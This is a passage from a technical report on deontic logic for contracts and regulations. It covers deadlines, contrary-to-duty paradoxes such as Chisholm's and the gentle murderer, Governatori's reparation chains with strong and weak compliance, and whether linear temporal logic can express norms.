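- For Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, it is the norm (delivered, paid, 30). Since "delivered" stays true, the norm must block itself, as with the alarm.
- In the logic of Kharraz and colleagues, it is a duty to perform the action "pay" in the interval [0, 30] after the action "deliver".
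- In DeoTEL, "delivered" starts a repeater that stops at "paid" or at *day30*, and another rule makes *day30* true at the right moment.

### Why a commitment needs a deadline

All these notations require a deadline of some kind. For contracts, Hvitved derives this requirement from his definition of a contract as a function from traces of timestamped events to verdicts. A verdict is either that everyone complied or that certain parties committed a breach at a certain time. If the verdict is a breach at time τ, every other trace with the same events up to τ must receive the same verdict, so later events cannot undo a breach.

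Suppose a contract requires only that Buyer eventually pay, and consider an infinite trace in which Buyer never does. If this trace is a breach, the breach must have a date, say day 500. But another trace has the same events up to day 500, and in it Buyer pays on day 501. By the rule about verdicts, that trace is also a breach, even though Buyer paid. The same argument works for any other date, so no contract in Hvitved's sense can contain this duty.

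Hvitved proves in general that compliance with a contract is a safety property, meaning that every infinite trace that fails to comply has a finite beginning that no later events can make compliant. "Eventually" expresses a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) reflects this difference by calling an unfulfilled obligation "not satisfied" before its deadline and "violated" after it. Without a deadline, an obligation that is never fulfilled would stay "not satisfied" forever.

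The proof depends on the requirement that every breach have a date, which Hvitved includes in the definition because he wants to monitor contracts as they run. Broersen reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of obligation. A smoker who must stop at some unspecified time, like the buyer who must eventually pay, can put it off forever without violating the duty, and most deontic logicians would say that a duty must be possible to violate.

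Broersen also considers a counterexample in which a borrower must return a library book, with no date set, and seems to violate that duty by burning the book. Broersen replies that this treats the duty to return the book as a duty not to destroy it. The reply is sound, because a borrower could keep the book for life without destroying or returning it. But the example shows that a violation can become definite even when no date is set. Hvitved's model can represent this as a breach at the moment of burning.

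The traffic rule also passes Hvitved's test, because a turn without a signal is a violation visible in a finite trace. His condition therefore guarantees that any breach happens at a definite time, but not that a party who does nothing will ever be in breach. If a landlord must repair the roof before letting the flat again, the landlord can put off both indefinitely without breaching the contract. To prevent this, the contract needs to set a date for the repair or tie it to an event that the landlord cannot postpone.

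## Contrary-to-duty obligations: what one ought to do having done wrong

A deadline fixes when a party is in violation, and contracts usually state what the party must do then. In the printer contract, Buyer must pay the second half within 30 days and owes a fine if the money does not arrive. The duty to pay the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies when Buyer has not met another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as apologising to a friend one has hurt, or confessing if one is guilty. Logicians have struggled to formalise these duties since 1963, when the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic could not do it.

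### Chisholm's four sentences

Standard deontic logic adds three rules for O to ordinary propositional logic:

- If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* are true, so is O*q*.
- O*p* and O¬*p* are never both true.
- Every logical truth is obligatory.

The arrow is the "if" of propositional logic, so *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Provided that at least one world is acceptable, the rules match the picture described earlier, in which *p* is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable worlds. Every logical consequence of something obligatory is therefore also obligatory.

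Chisholm's example concerns a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. Let *g* be "Jones goes" and *t* be "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*. By the first rule, O*g* and O(*g* → *t*) give O*t*, so Jones ought to tell them. But ¬*g* and ¬*g* → O¬*t* give O¬*t*, so he ought not to. The second rule forbids having both O*t* and O¬*t*, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

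The two conditional sentences can each be written in another way, with O either outside or inside the conditional. This gives four versions in all, and none of them works:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Contradiction |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
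| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

In the second version, *g* → O*t* is true simply because *g* is false. For the same reason, it would be true that if Jones goes, he ought to burn the neighbours' house down. In the third version, O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) follows from O*g*, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and any conditional that begins with ¬*g* is therefore true in all of them. But O(¬*g* → *t*) follows too, so the sentence doesn't determine what Jones should do if he stays at home.

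Dropping the rule against conflicting duties would remove the contradiction from the first version, but Jones would still have a duty to tell them and a duty not to. The remaining rules combine these into a duty to do both. Since anything follows from a contradiction, everything would then be obligatory.

The second version is also defective because it yields both O*g* and O¬*t*, and hence O(*g* ∧ ¬*t*), a duty to turn up unannounced. In the encyclopedia's example, one promises to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if one does not. The same reasoning then yields a duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The result is consistent, but nobody would infer it from the original sentences.

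According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians accept that no combination of O with this arrow can express a contrary-to-duty obligation. They disagree about what should replace it. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that the puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how "ought" depends on context and how to formalise conditional duties. New proposals continue to appear. For example, Rossi, Sprenger and a co-author (2025) keep an ordinary obligation operator but give the conditional three truth values.

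### The gentle murderer

A second puzzle, which Forrester published in 1984, does without the conditional that caused trouble in Chisholm's second sentence. John Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. With *k* for "Doe kills her" and *m* for "Doe kills her gently", the sentences become O¬*k*, *k* → O*m* and *k*, and the derivation is short:

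1. From *k* and *k* → O*m*, Doe ought to kill her gently: O*m*.
2. Killing her gently entails killing her, so Doe ought to kill her: O*k*.
3. O*k* contradicts O¬*k*.

The second step is unacceptable even before the contradiction. It relies on the principle that the consequences of a duty are duties, which also produced Ross's paradox about the letter. One has to reject either that principle or the inference in the first step. Rewriting the conditional as O(*k* → *m*) does not help, because the conditional then follows from O¬*k*, just as Chisholm's third sentence followed from his first.

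Ordinary rules can have this form too. A company might forbid its staff to send customer records abroad, and require them to encrypt any they do send. Nobody would conclude that an employee who sends records abroad ought to send them.

### Ranking the worlds that fall short

One reply is to rank all the worlds instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A conditional obligation O(*q*/*p*) is then true if *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. For Jones, a suitable ranking from best to worst would be:

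1. He goes and tells them.
2. He neither goes nor tells them.
3. He goes without telling them.
4. He tells them and does not go.

The best world is one where the man goes to help his neighbours, so he ought to go. Among the worlds where he goes, the best is one where he tells them he is coming, and among those where he does not go, the best is one where he does not tell them. All of Chisholm's sentences are then true, and none follows from the rest. Doe's case works the same way. The best worlds contain no killing, and among the worlds with a killing, the best are those where it is gentle.

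The contradiction disappears because this logic allows only one of the two inferences that produced it. Factual detachment goes from "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory" and the fact that *p* to the conclusion that *q* is obligatory. Deontic detachment reaches the same conclusion from the same conditional and the premise that *p* is obligatory. Willer, in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, calls it received wisdom that one must choose between them. With ranked worlds, deontic detachment is valid but factual detachment is not, because the actual world may not be among the best.

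The price is that the four sentences now imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, although he is not. Won, in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, considers this the real difficulty and distinguishes three situations that the sentences might describe:

- Jones can still catch a train tonight. He ought to go, and he ought to tell them.
- Jones has missed the last train, and going was only the best thing he could have done. He ought not to tell them, and it is no longer true that he ought to go.
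- Jones has missed the last train, and going was his duty, perhaps because he is a firefighter. He ought not to tell them, but his duty to go still stands and he has violated it.

Ranked worlds fit the first situation. They also fit the second if one leaves out every world where Jones goes, because in the best of the remaining worlds he does not tell them. But leaving those worlds out also removes the duty to go, so ranked worlds cannot represent the third situation. Won's explanation is that "ought" sometimes states a rule and sometimes a judgment about what is best in the circumstances, and that a rule stays in place when someone breaks it.

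This objection is serious for contracts, which need the third situation. A creditor wants to record that the customer violated the duty to pay the invoice and to conclude that the customer now owes a fine. Without factual detachment, a clause that imposes a fine on late payers does not imply that any particular late payer owes one.

Carmo and Jones tried to keep both conclusions by using two kinds of obligation. In their logic, if you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes a duty too easy to escape. As long as you can still change your mind and keep the promise, deciding to break it should not replace the duty that guides your conduct. Kjos-Hanssen found a conflict between some of the logic's semantic conditions in 2017, Carmo and Jones published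 a revised version in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continues this work.

Bonevac instead uses a defeasible conditional. When the two kinds of detachment conflict, factual detachment takes precedence, so the person who breaks the promise ought to apologise. But the duty not to apologise then disappears, as if an exception had defeated it. A broken duty, unlike a defeated one, leaves a violation, so any contract language built on defeasible rules has to distinguish the two.

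### Duties that hold at different times

In the promise example, the conflicting duties seem to hold on different days. On Monday you can still keep the promise, so you ought to help your friend on Friday and ought not to apologise on Saturday. By the end of Friday you have broken it, so you ought to apologise on Saturday. A logic that attaches a time to each obligation can derive both conclusions without contradiction, since the two duties never hold at the same time. It restricts factual detachment to conditions that are already settled. On Monday it is not settled that you will break your promise, even if you will, so no duty to apologise arises yet.

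This suits the printer contract well, because the duty to pay the fine begins only when the deadline for the second half has passed.

It suits Chisholm's own example less well. Broersen reads the second sentence as "if one helps, first one has to tell", so Jones would have to tell his neighbours before he goes. While he is deciding whether to tell them, he could still go, so the duty not to tell them has not yet arisen. By the time he is definitely not going, he may already have told them. Broersen therefore treats Jones's problem as a choice between the penalties attached to his duties, based on which he would rather suffer. The logic contains no ranking of penalties.

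A harder case, from Prakken and Sergot, removes the time difference. Under the rules for a holiday cottage, there must be no dog, and if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. There is a dog. All these rules apply at once, and the dog and the sign are present or absent at the same moment. The first two rules imply that there ought to be no sign. The third rule and the settled fact that there is a dog imply that there ought to be one. The contradiction remains even if the same time is added to every sentence.

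The time-indexed logic that the encyclopedia examines treats present facts as settled and requires that a duty can still be fulfilled. While there is a dog, it therefore cannot be true that there ought to be no dog at that moment, so the rule against dogs contradicts the dog's presence even without the rule about signs. But a maintenance obligation can remain in force while it is being violated, and a checker must be able to report this. If a factory must keep its fire alarm on, and must post a guard whenever the alarm is off, the manager is violating the first duty for as long as the second applies.

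### Duties to act

A third approach attaches obligations to actions instead of to states of affairs. Prisacariu and Schneider (2011), in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*, develop a language called CL on this basis. It borrows from dynamic logic, a logic of programs, the notation [*a*]*C*, which means that *C* holds after action *a*. They write *a̅* for the complement of *a*, which covers the immediate actions that depart from *a*. Their translation of Chisholm's first three sentences is:

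- O(*a*): Jones ought to go.
- [*a*]O(*b*): after going, he ought to tell them.
- [*a̅*]O(*b̅*): after not going, he ought to do something other than tell them.

The two duties about telling never conflict because they hold in different states, one reached by going and the other by not going. In CL the first and third lines form a single clause, because each obligation can carry a reparation that takes effect in the next state if the bearer violates the obligation. CL also avoids Ross's paradox.

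In an earlier logic of this kind, Meyer defined a forbidden action as one that leads to a state of violation. Anglberger pointed out that, in this logic, every action after a forbidden one is forbidden too. If Jones ought to go, then after not going he is forbidden to do anything, including telling and not telling, so the third sentence follows from the first. This derivation does not carry over to CL, because CL does not define duties in terms of violation states.

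Prisacariu and Schneider acknowledge that CL does not capture the wording of the classic examples. In the second line of their translation, Jones has to go first and then announce that he is coming. They list the gentle murderer among the problems that CL rules out, but it does so by again moving the duty to after the act, and a duty that arises only after the killing cannot govern how Doe carries it out. The rule about encrypting records would fail for the same reason, as would the cottage rules, which require the sign while the dog is there. The modeller would have to rewrite such rules, for example by treating "send unencrypted" and "send encrypted" as separate actions with different consequences.

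The translation also omits the fourth sentence, that Jones does not go. Meyer's logic had the same gap, which Meyer suggested filling with a statement that an action has been done. The encyclopedia shows that this brings back the pragmatic oddity, because the original duty still holds when the duty to apologise arises, and the two combine.

CL's obligations last for only one step unless a further operator repeats them. If a customer fails to pay an invoice in that step, they then owe only the fine, unless the modeller restates the original debt. CL also does not represent real time, so it cannot directly express a 30-day deadline. Its obligations apply only to actions, which excludes duties such as having €5,000 in a bank account.

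Starting the second duty after the violation has the practical advantage of distinguishing a contrary-to-duty obligation from a choice. Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, ask whether someone who must do *a*, and must do *b* if they fail, can comply by doing *b* at once. If so, the contract offers a choice between the two. If the second duty begins only when the first is violated, doing *b* early does not count.

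The moment of violation has to be definite. In an example from Pace and Schneider, the law requires people to hand in Form A on Monday and Form B on Tuesday, unless officials prevent them. John spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him at midnight, as Tuesday begins. The police argue that he broke the law on Monday. His lawyer replies that the duty covered both forms and that officials stopped him from completing it. Pace and Schneider propose that a contract fails as soon as nobody can satisfy it any longer. Under that rule, John is in violation at the end of Monday, before the arrest.

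### Duties triggered by facts and by violations

van der Torre and Tan define contrary-to-duty obligations as those in force only if someone has violated another obligation. Most of the formulas above do not require that much. Chisholm's third sentence, for example, begins "if Jones does not go", and would apply to Jones even if he had no duty to go. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, separates the two cases:

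- A duty triggered by a fact has the form ¬*p* → O*q*.
- A duty triggered by a violation has the form (O*p* ∧ ¬*p*) → O*q*.

The forms give the same result if O*p* always holds, and differ when *p* is not obligatory, for example because of an exception. Governatori's example is a privacy statute that forbids collecting personal data without a court order and lets an unlawful collector make amends by destroying the data. The rule "If you collected the data, destroy it" would also bind an investigator who had a court order and needed to keep the data as evidence, while "If you collected it unlawfully, destroy it" would bind only unlawful collectors.

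Some duties should depend on a fact and others on a violation. If the neighbours tell Jones that they no longer need help, he still ought not to tell them he is coming when he is not, so this duty should depend on the fact that he is not coming. If your friend releases you from your promise, you have nothing to apologise for, so the duty to apologise should depend on a violation.

The fine in the printer contract must also depend on a violation. If returning the printer cancels the second instalment, a rule that imposes the fine whenever that instalment has not arrived by 31 January would penalise a Buyer who had returned the printer in time. A checker must therefore use Force as well as State to establish that Buyer still owed the instalment at the deadline. It must also record the violation at that point, because an obligation that lapses at its deadline, like the baker's, will no longer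 be in Force when the checker determines what is owed because of the violation.

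## Reparation chains and when a violation counts as repaired

A norm that fines only violators must refer to the duty they violated as well as to the facts. In *Logic of Violations*, Governatori and Rotolo (2006) join the duty and its reparation in one formula with a new connective, ⊗. O*a* ⊗ O*b* means that *a* is obligatory and that, if the bearer violates this obligation, *b* becomes obligatory and repairs the violation. More obligations can follow, each repairing the violation of the one before, and the whole formula is a reparation chain.

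Governatori gives the example of a restaurant that may sell alcohol:

restaurant, [P] sell alcohol ⇒ [OM] show licence ⊗ [OANPNP] pay fine

The conditions are to the left of the arrow, and [P] marks a permission. The first link is a maintenance obligation, and the second is a non-preemptive achievement obligation.

Suppose the licence hangs by the door from Monday and a waiter takes it down on Thursday. Until Thursday, only the first link is in force, and the restaurant cannot pay the fine in advance. Taking the licence down violates the first link, which brings the duty to pay into force.

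Governatori and Rotolo describe a chain as a disjunction in which the order matters. In ordinary logic, "*a*, or if not *a* then *b*" is equivalent to "*a* or *b*", and so to "*b* or *a*". A restaurant could then treat showing the licence and paying the fine as equally good. With ⊗, the earlier link is always preferable. Some other properties follow from this reading:

- *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *a* is equivalent to *a* ⊗ *b*, because anyone who reaches the third link has already failed to do *a*.
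- *a* ⊗ ¬*a* requires nothing, because whatever the bearer does satisfies one of the links.
- A permission can appear only as the last link. It can repair a violation, for example by entitling a customer to charge a late supplier, but nobody can violate it, so nothing can come after it.

It is unclear how much of this needs a new logic. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) translates a substantial fragment of the logics built on ⊗ into classical modal logic.

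### Merging separate norms into a chain

Contracts often state a duty in one clause and the penalty in another. Governatori and Milosevic, in *Dealing with contract violations*, argue that nobody can determine the meaning of a clause in isolation, and they use a rule from the earlier paper to put the pieces together. Let Γ and Δ stand for any further conditions:

From Γ ⇒ O*a* and Δ, ¬*a* ⇒ O*b*, derive Γ, Δ ⇒ O*a* ⊗ O*b*.

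If one norm requires *a*, and another requires *b* when *a* has not happened, the rule treats *b* as the reparation for violating the first norm. The rule also extends existing chains. If the second norm's conditions include the failure of several consecutive links, the rule places its duty directly after the last of them.

Their example is a contract for computing services. The supplier must provide a service that meets an agreed standard of quality. If it does not, the supplier must replace it within three days of being notified, and otherwise must refund the purchaser and pay a $1,000 penalty. Governatori and Milosevic treat the invoice as the event that starts these duties. Written separately, the supplier's duties are:

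1. invoice ⇒ O*quality*
2. invoice, ¬*quality* ⇒ O*replace*
3. invoice, ¬*quality*, ¬*replace* ⇒ O*refund*

Norm 2 applies when the duty in norm 1 has failed, so the two merge:

4. invoice ⇒ O*quality* ⊗ O*replace*

Norm 3 applies when both links of norm 4 have failed, so its duty goes at the end:

5. invoice ⇒ O*quality* ⊗ O*replace* ⊗ O*refund*

Norms 1 to 4 are now redundant because norm 5 includes their content, so the modeller can remove them and keep only norm 5. Norms 1 and 4 have the same condition as norm 5 and state only the beginning of its chain. Norms 2 and 3 add the failure of the first one or two links to that condition and then state the next link.

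Hvitved reports that, in a later version of the language, repeated merging and removal always ends in the same normal form. A program can therefore determine whether two contracts are equivalent by comparing their normal forms.

A norm is redundant only if its conditions match exactly. Governatori and Milosevic leave the invoice out of norm 3 in their own version of the second merger, so the norm is not redundant under their definition. It stays in the contract alongside the chain and requires a refund even from a supplier who never sent an invoice. The privacy statute has the same problem. Merging "If you collected the data, destroy it" with the prohibition on collecting data without a court order adds a duty triggered by violating the prohibition. But the original norm remains, and because collection alone triggers it, it still binds an investigator who had an order.

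The rule also treats too many duties as reparations. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. The rule merges these duties into *go* ⊗ *not tell*, which implies that not telling the neighbours he is coming makes up for not going. A contrary-to-duty obligation may only limit the damage or settle what to do next, so the modeller has to check whether each merged link repairs the violation before it.

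Governatori and Rotolo's original system has a second rule, for norms that conflict over a reparation. It derives *a* ⊗ *c* from *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* and *a* ⊗ ¬*b* ⊗ *d*. Suppose one norm requires a supplier of faulty goods to replace them or else give a refund, and another forbids the supplier to replace them, with paying for a repair as the reparation. The supplier cannot comply with both, so the rule drops the replacement and leaves the refund. Taking the norms in the opposite order leaves the repair. A supplier who replaces the goods has satisfied the first norm and owes only the repair under the second, but the derived chains require the refund too.

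### Strong and weak compliance

Governatori's 2014 definition of repair uses a function, Comp, that assigns to each obligation the set of obligations that repair it. An obligation *o* counts as repaired in a trace if the bearer has violated it and each obligation in Comp(*o*) meets one of two conditions:

- the bearer has not violated it, or
- the bearer has violated it, but it has been repaired in turn.

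The second condition makes the definition recursive. Governatori also offers a stricter version without that condition, in which a reparation that is violated and then itself repaired does not make amends for the original violation.

A trace is strongly compliant if it contains no violations, and weakly compliant if every violation in it has been repaired. For the supplier's three-link chain, the results are:

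| What the supplier does | Links violated | Recursive definition | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides a good service | None | Strongly compliant | Strongly compliant |
| Provides a faulty service and replaces it in time | *quality* | Weakly compliant | Weakly compliant |
| Does not replace it, but refunds and pays the penalty | *quality*, *replace* | Weakly compliant | Not compliant |
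| Does none of these | All three | Not compliant | Not compliant |

In the third row, the refund repairs the failure to replace the service. Under the recursive definition, the faulty service then counts as repaired too, so the trace is weakly compliant. Under the stricter version, only a timely replacement could have repaired the faulty service. No link after the second can therefore make a trace weakly compliant under that version, although later links still create duties.

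The appropriate version depends on what the last link compensates for. A refund with a $1,000 penalty can reasonably settle the whole matter. But suppose the restaurant must show its licence, or else pay a €500 fine, or else pay a €50 surcharge for missing the date of the fine. Under the recursive definition, a restaurant that pays only the €50 has repaired everything. The stricter version avoids this result, and so does a last link that requires the full €550.

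The table's last row relies on a condition missing from the definition. Nothing repairs a failure to refund, so Comp(*refund*) is empty. Every member of an empty set meets any condition, so the definition, read literally, counts the missing refund as repaired. By recursion, the other two violations are also repaired, and a supplier who does nothing is weakly compliant. Governatori clearly does not intend this, since he writes that some violations cannot be repaired and that an unrepaired one makes a process non-compliant. He separately defines a "compensable" obligation as one that has reparations, all of which come into force in the trace. The definition of repair works if it applies only to compensable obligations.

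The definition also depends only on whether the bearer has violated an obligation somewhere in the trace, not on how long the violation lasts. A restaurant that takes down its licence, pays one fine and never puts the licence back is weakly compliant. If the regulator wants a fine for each day, the modeller needs a separate obligation for each day.

In describing his compliance checker, Regorous, Governatori calls a process "weakly compliant" if at least one of its traces complies, although his own definitions call this partial compliance. Regorous accepts a process as compliant if every trace is at least weakly compliant in the sense used in this report, so a process can pass even if some of its traces contain violations.

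### Other ways to attach a reparation

In CL, Prisacariu and Schneider write each obligation's reparation as a subscript. O<sub>C</sub>(*a*) is an obligation to do *a* with clause C as its reparation, and F<sub>C</sub>(*a*) is a prohibition on *a* with the same reparation. C can be any clause, including an obligation with its own reparation, so the supplier's chain becomes O<sub>C</sub>(*quality*), where C is O<sub>D</sub>(*replace*) and D is O(*refund*).

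This design needs no merging rule, because the drafter states which reparation belongs to which obligation. It also allows two obligations with the same content to carry different reparations, which Governatori's Comp cannot do because it depends only on an obligation's content. However, a general clause such as "any violation costs €50" must be repeated in every obligation.

The Business Contract Language connects duties through events. When the supplier violates the quality policy, the monitor generates an event named after that policy. The replacement policy has this event as its condition, so the reparation depends on the violation and not merely on the faulty service.

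In *Contract Automata with Reparations*, Azzopardi, Pace and Schapachnik represent a contract as a diagram of states. Each state lists the duties and permissions in force, and the parties' actions lead to the next state. Their simpler design adds reparation transitions for violations. At an airport gate, for example, a passenger must present a boarding pass. If the passenger does anything else, a reparation transition leads to a state in which the passenger must go back to the check-in desk. This is a catch-all reparation because the same transition applies whichever clause of the state a party violates.

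A catch-all reparation is too crude when a state contains several clauses. Suppose a passenger may board with hand luggage and a coat. In these automata a permission binds the other party, so the airline violates it by refusing either item. If the crew refuses the luggage, it must put the luggage in the hold. If the crew refuses the coat, the passenger may report the matter. A catch-all reparation would give both refusals the same consequence.

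The second design therefore labels each transition with the violated clauses and the party responsible. For a passenger who boards, the example has one transition for no violation, one for each of the two refusals, and one for both. Each further clause can double the number of transitions, and Azzopardi and colleagues acknowledge that large contracts become hard to write and understand. But the labels also solve a problem with combining contracts. Without them, when two contracts with catch-all reparations run side by side, a violation may match two transitions and nothing determines which one applies.

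The simpler design marks each step, for each party, as satisfied, violated with a reparation available, or violated without one. In the design with labels, every violation counts as having a reparation available, because the diagram must contain a transition for each violation. In both designs, the mark for an available reparation is weaker than Governatori's notion of repair. For example, a passenger without a boarding pass gets this mark when sent back to the desk, even if the passenger never goes there.

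### Is a fine a penalty or a price?

A restaurant that doesn't display its licence but pays the fine is weakly compliant. One could say that it violated a duty and then repaired the violation, or that it paid for permission not to display the licence.

Governatori and Rotolo's account has elements of both views. They suggest that the bearer can read a norm with a sanction as "do x or you will be sanctioned", which leaves two acceptable options. But they add that the options differ in how ideal they are, and that violating the original duty does not cancel it. Their treatment of conflicts is closer to the idea of a price. Two opposite duties count as a conflict only if neither violation can be repaired. Suppose a conservation order requires a restaurant to keep its walls bare, while the licensing rule requires it to hang up its licence or pay a fine. These duties do not conflict in this logic,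 because the restaurant can leave the walls bare and pay.

Hvitved goes further and holds that a party breaches a contract only when the contract can no longer be completed, so a Buyer who pays late and then pays the fine has not breached it. He objects to writing the fine as a contrary-to-duty obligation because this assumes an implicit agreement that Buyer should try above all to pay on time. He argues that a contract should not rely on implicit agreements, since the parties may have conflicting interests, and that a Seller who wants punctual payment should make lateness expensive enough.

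He applies the same reasoning to the gentle murderer. A contract about killing would have to attach a penalty, such as jail, to gentle killing, and someone who killed gently and served the sentence would not have breached it. On this view, the printer contract's fine is "merely an alternative payment method", and a notation that represents it as a response to a violation misdescribes the contract.

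A lawyer replied to Hvitved in a 2020 blog post, *Who's to Blame?*. The lawyer compares Hvitved's position to that of a driver who earns enough to pay for speeding tickets and so treats the speed limit as optional. The lawyer points out that the duty not to kill is explicit in the text. The lawyer also rejects the demand that contracts contain nothing implicit, because a contract is a promise that courts will enforce, and the parties do not have to write down that breaking it has consequences.

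The first of these objections is convincing. A chain states explicitly which duty comes first, so it needs no implicit agreement. Hvitved is right that a ranking alone gives a self-interested party no reason to follow it, but this concerns motivation. A contract can still state a duty that someone has little incentive to perform.

Weak compliance also addresses Hvitved's worry that, if the fine is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a party who pays it will count as a violator even though the contract has been fulfilled. With two grades of compliance, a checker can report the violation and still accept the trace. Governatori writes that reparations can express less ideal alternatives or impose sanctions. His example of a sanction comes from a deed for contributors to the YAWL software project, who give certain warranties and must cover the YAWL Foundation's losses if they breach them. It would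 be strange to read this as a choice between giving true warranties and paying for false ones.

A violation can also matter after the bearer has repaired it. Under the services contract, invoices not paid within seven days incur 5% interest, and the supplier may terminate after three late payments. A purchaser who pays late three times, with interest, has repaired every delay, but the supplier may still end the contract. A drafter who treats late payment as an option rather than a violation can get the same result by counting late payments, but the termination clause suggests the parties did not regard interest as the ordinary price of paying later.

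L4, a contract language from Legalese, lets the drafter mark a clause as an obligation with the keyword MUST or as an option with DO, according to Legalese's *Module 6*. The keyword LEST introduces what follows if the bearer does not comply. Legalese's *How obligations unfold* gives "pay on time, or pay more within a further period" as a typical use, and explains that LEST names the outcome the law disfavors. A late fee written with MUST and LEST therefore makes explicit that paying on time is preferred.

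The result does not preserve the distinction between a duty and an option, though. An L4 contract whose last remaining duty is a payment ends as "fulfilled" whether the buyer paid on time or paid the higher amount later. A program that receives only this final verdict therefore cannot determine whether a violation occurred, even though the distinction is clear in the contract's text.

### The printer's late fine

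Suppose the late half and the fine are due together, as in most of Hvitved's encodings. Buyer's duties then form a chain with two links, the first to pay €100 by 31 January and the second to pay €110 by 14 February. The two views give these results:

| What Buyer does | As a reparation chain | In Hvitved's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pays €100 on 20 January | Strongly compliant | No breach |
| Pays €110 on 10 February | Weakly compliant: violation on 31 January, repaired on 10 February | No breach |
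| Pays nothing by 14 February | Not compliant: violations on 31 January and 14 February | Breach on 14 February |

A trace is at least weakly compliant exactly when Hvitved finds no breach. This also holds for any chain of obligations under the recursive definition, because both tests fail only when the bearer violates the last link. Under the stricter version, the two tests can give different results, as they do for the supplier who refunds the purchaser without replacing the service.

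The two approaches give different results while the contract is still running. On 5 February, Buyer has missed the payment and has nine days left to pay the larger sum. A checker that uses the chain reports a violation that is not yet repaired, whereas on Hvitved's account there is no breach to report. If Buyer asks for a second printer on credit that day, Seller would want to know about the missed payment.

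The amounts and dates don't determine which view is correct, because "Buyer may pay €100 within 30 days or €110 within 44 days" would require the same payments without making late payment a violation. The wording of the actual contract suggests that Buyer has a duty to pay within 30 days, since it imposes a "fine" if Buyer "fails to pay".

The result also depends on what the reparation contains. If the second link requires only the €10 fine, a Buyer who pays the fine and never pays the late half is weakly compliant. This is true even if the first link is perdurant. The duty to pay the €100 would then remain in force, but under Governatori's definition, repair depends only on the obligations in Comp, which contains only the fine. To rule this out, the modeller has to put the late half into Comp as well, or combine the two sums in one link.

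A chain is the safer encoding for a clause like this one, because a program can work out Hvitved's verdict from the dates of the violations and repairs but cannot recover the missed payment of 31 January from a verdict of "no breach". If the parties meant to give Buyer the option of paying €10 for two more weeks, the drafter should write a choice instead, because a chain would record the use of that option as a violation.

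## Can temporal logic express these norms?

Each of the languages in the last section has a special way to mark duties or reparations. Many compliance tools do without one and state their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"). A bank's rule that staff may open an account only if its risk is low becomes G(*open* → *low risk*). Such formulas can be tested by model checking, an established technique in which a program checks a formula against every trace of a system. Governatori suggests that the success of model checking in industry is one reason for the interest in temporal logic for norms.

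LTL was the most common single language in the review by López and Hildebrandt, whose search ended in September 2017, but its lead was small. Seven of the 46 studies used it, four of them from one European project, COMPAS. Two related deontic languages, one of them the Formal Contract Language, together appeared in nine. In one COMPAS study, researchers derived 118 controls from 52 requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, security standards and internal policies, and generated rules in LTL.

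Temporal logic has been applied less to statutes than to software. Researchers have written temporal-logic policies with over 1,000 operators for computer protocols, but *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) reports that no legal study had reached that scale. Earlier work on privacy law covered smaller portions of it, often with interpretations made for one application.

### A statute with three sections

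The dispute over whether LTL suits norms at all turns on the fictional privacy statute from which Governatori drew his example of an unlawful collector. In full, it has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorises it.
2. Someone who collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

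The statute defines the two kinds of information so that they do not overlap. The statute is invented, but sections of Australia's 2012 privacy legislation have the same structure.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time. It then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread, which repairs the violation of Section 1. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so under Section 3 it had no permission to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors. All of them said without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal.

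Let *A* be "the company collects personal information", *B* "it destroys that information unread", *C* "a court order authorises the collection" and *D* "it collects medical information". The correct verdicts are:

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| *C* | Compliant |
| No *C*, no *A*, no *D* | Compliant |
| No *C*, but *A* and *B*, no *D* | Weakly compliant |
| No *C*, but *A* without *B* | Not compliant |
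| No *C*, but *D* | Not compliant, whatever else happens |

### Four formulas and a paradox

Governatori's argument that LTL gets this statute wrong has four premises:

1. To check compliance in temporal logic, one translates each norm into a formula. Conduct complies if all the formulas are true of it.
2. A prohibition has to be respected at every moment, so "*A* is forbidden" becomes G¬*A*.
3. Whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so "*A* is permitted" becomes ¬G¬*A*. This is equivalent to F*A*, which means that *A* happens at some time.
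4. Conduct is still legal if every violation in it has been repaired, so the formulas should be true of it.

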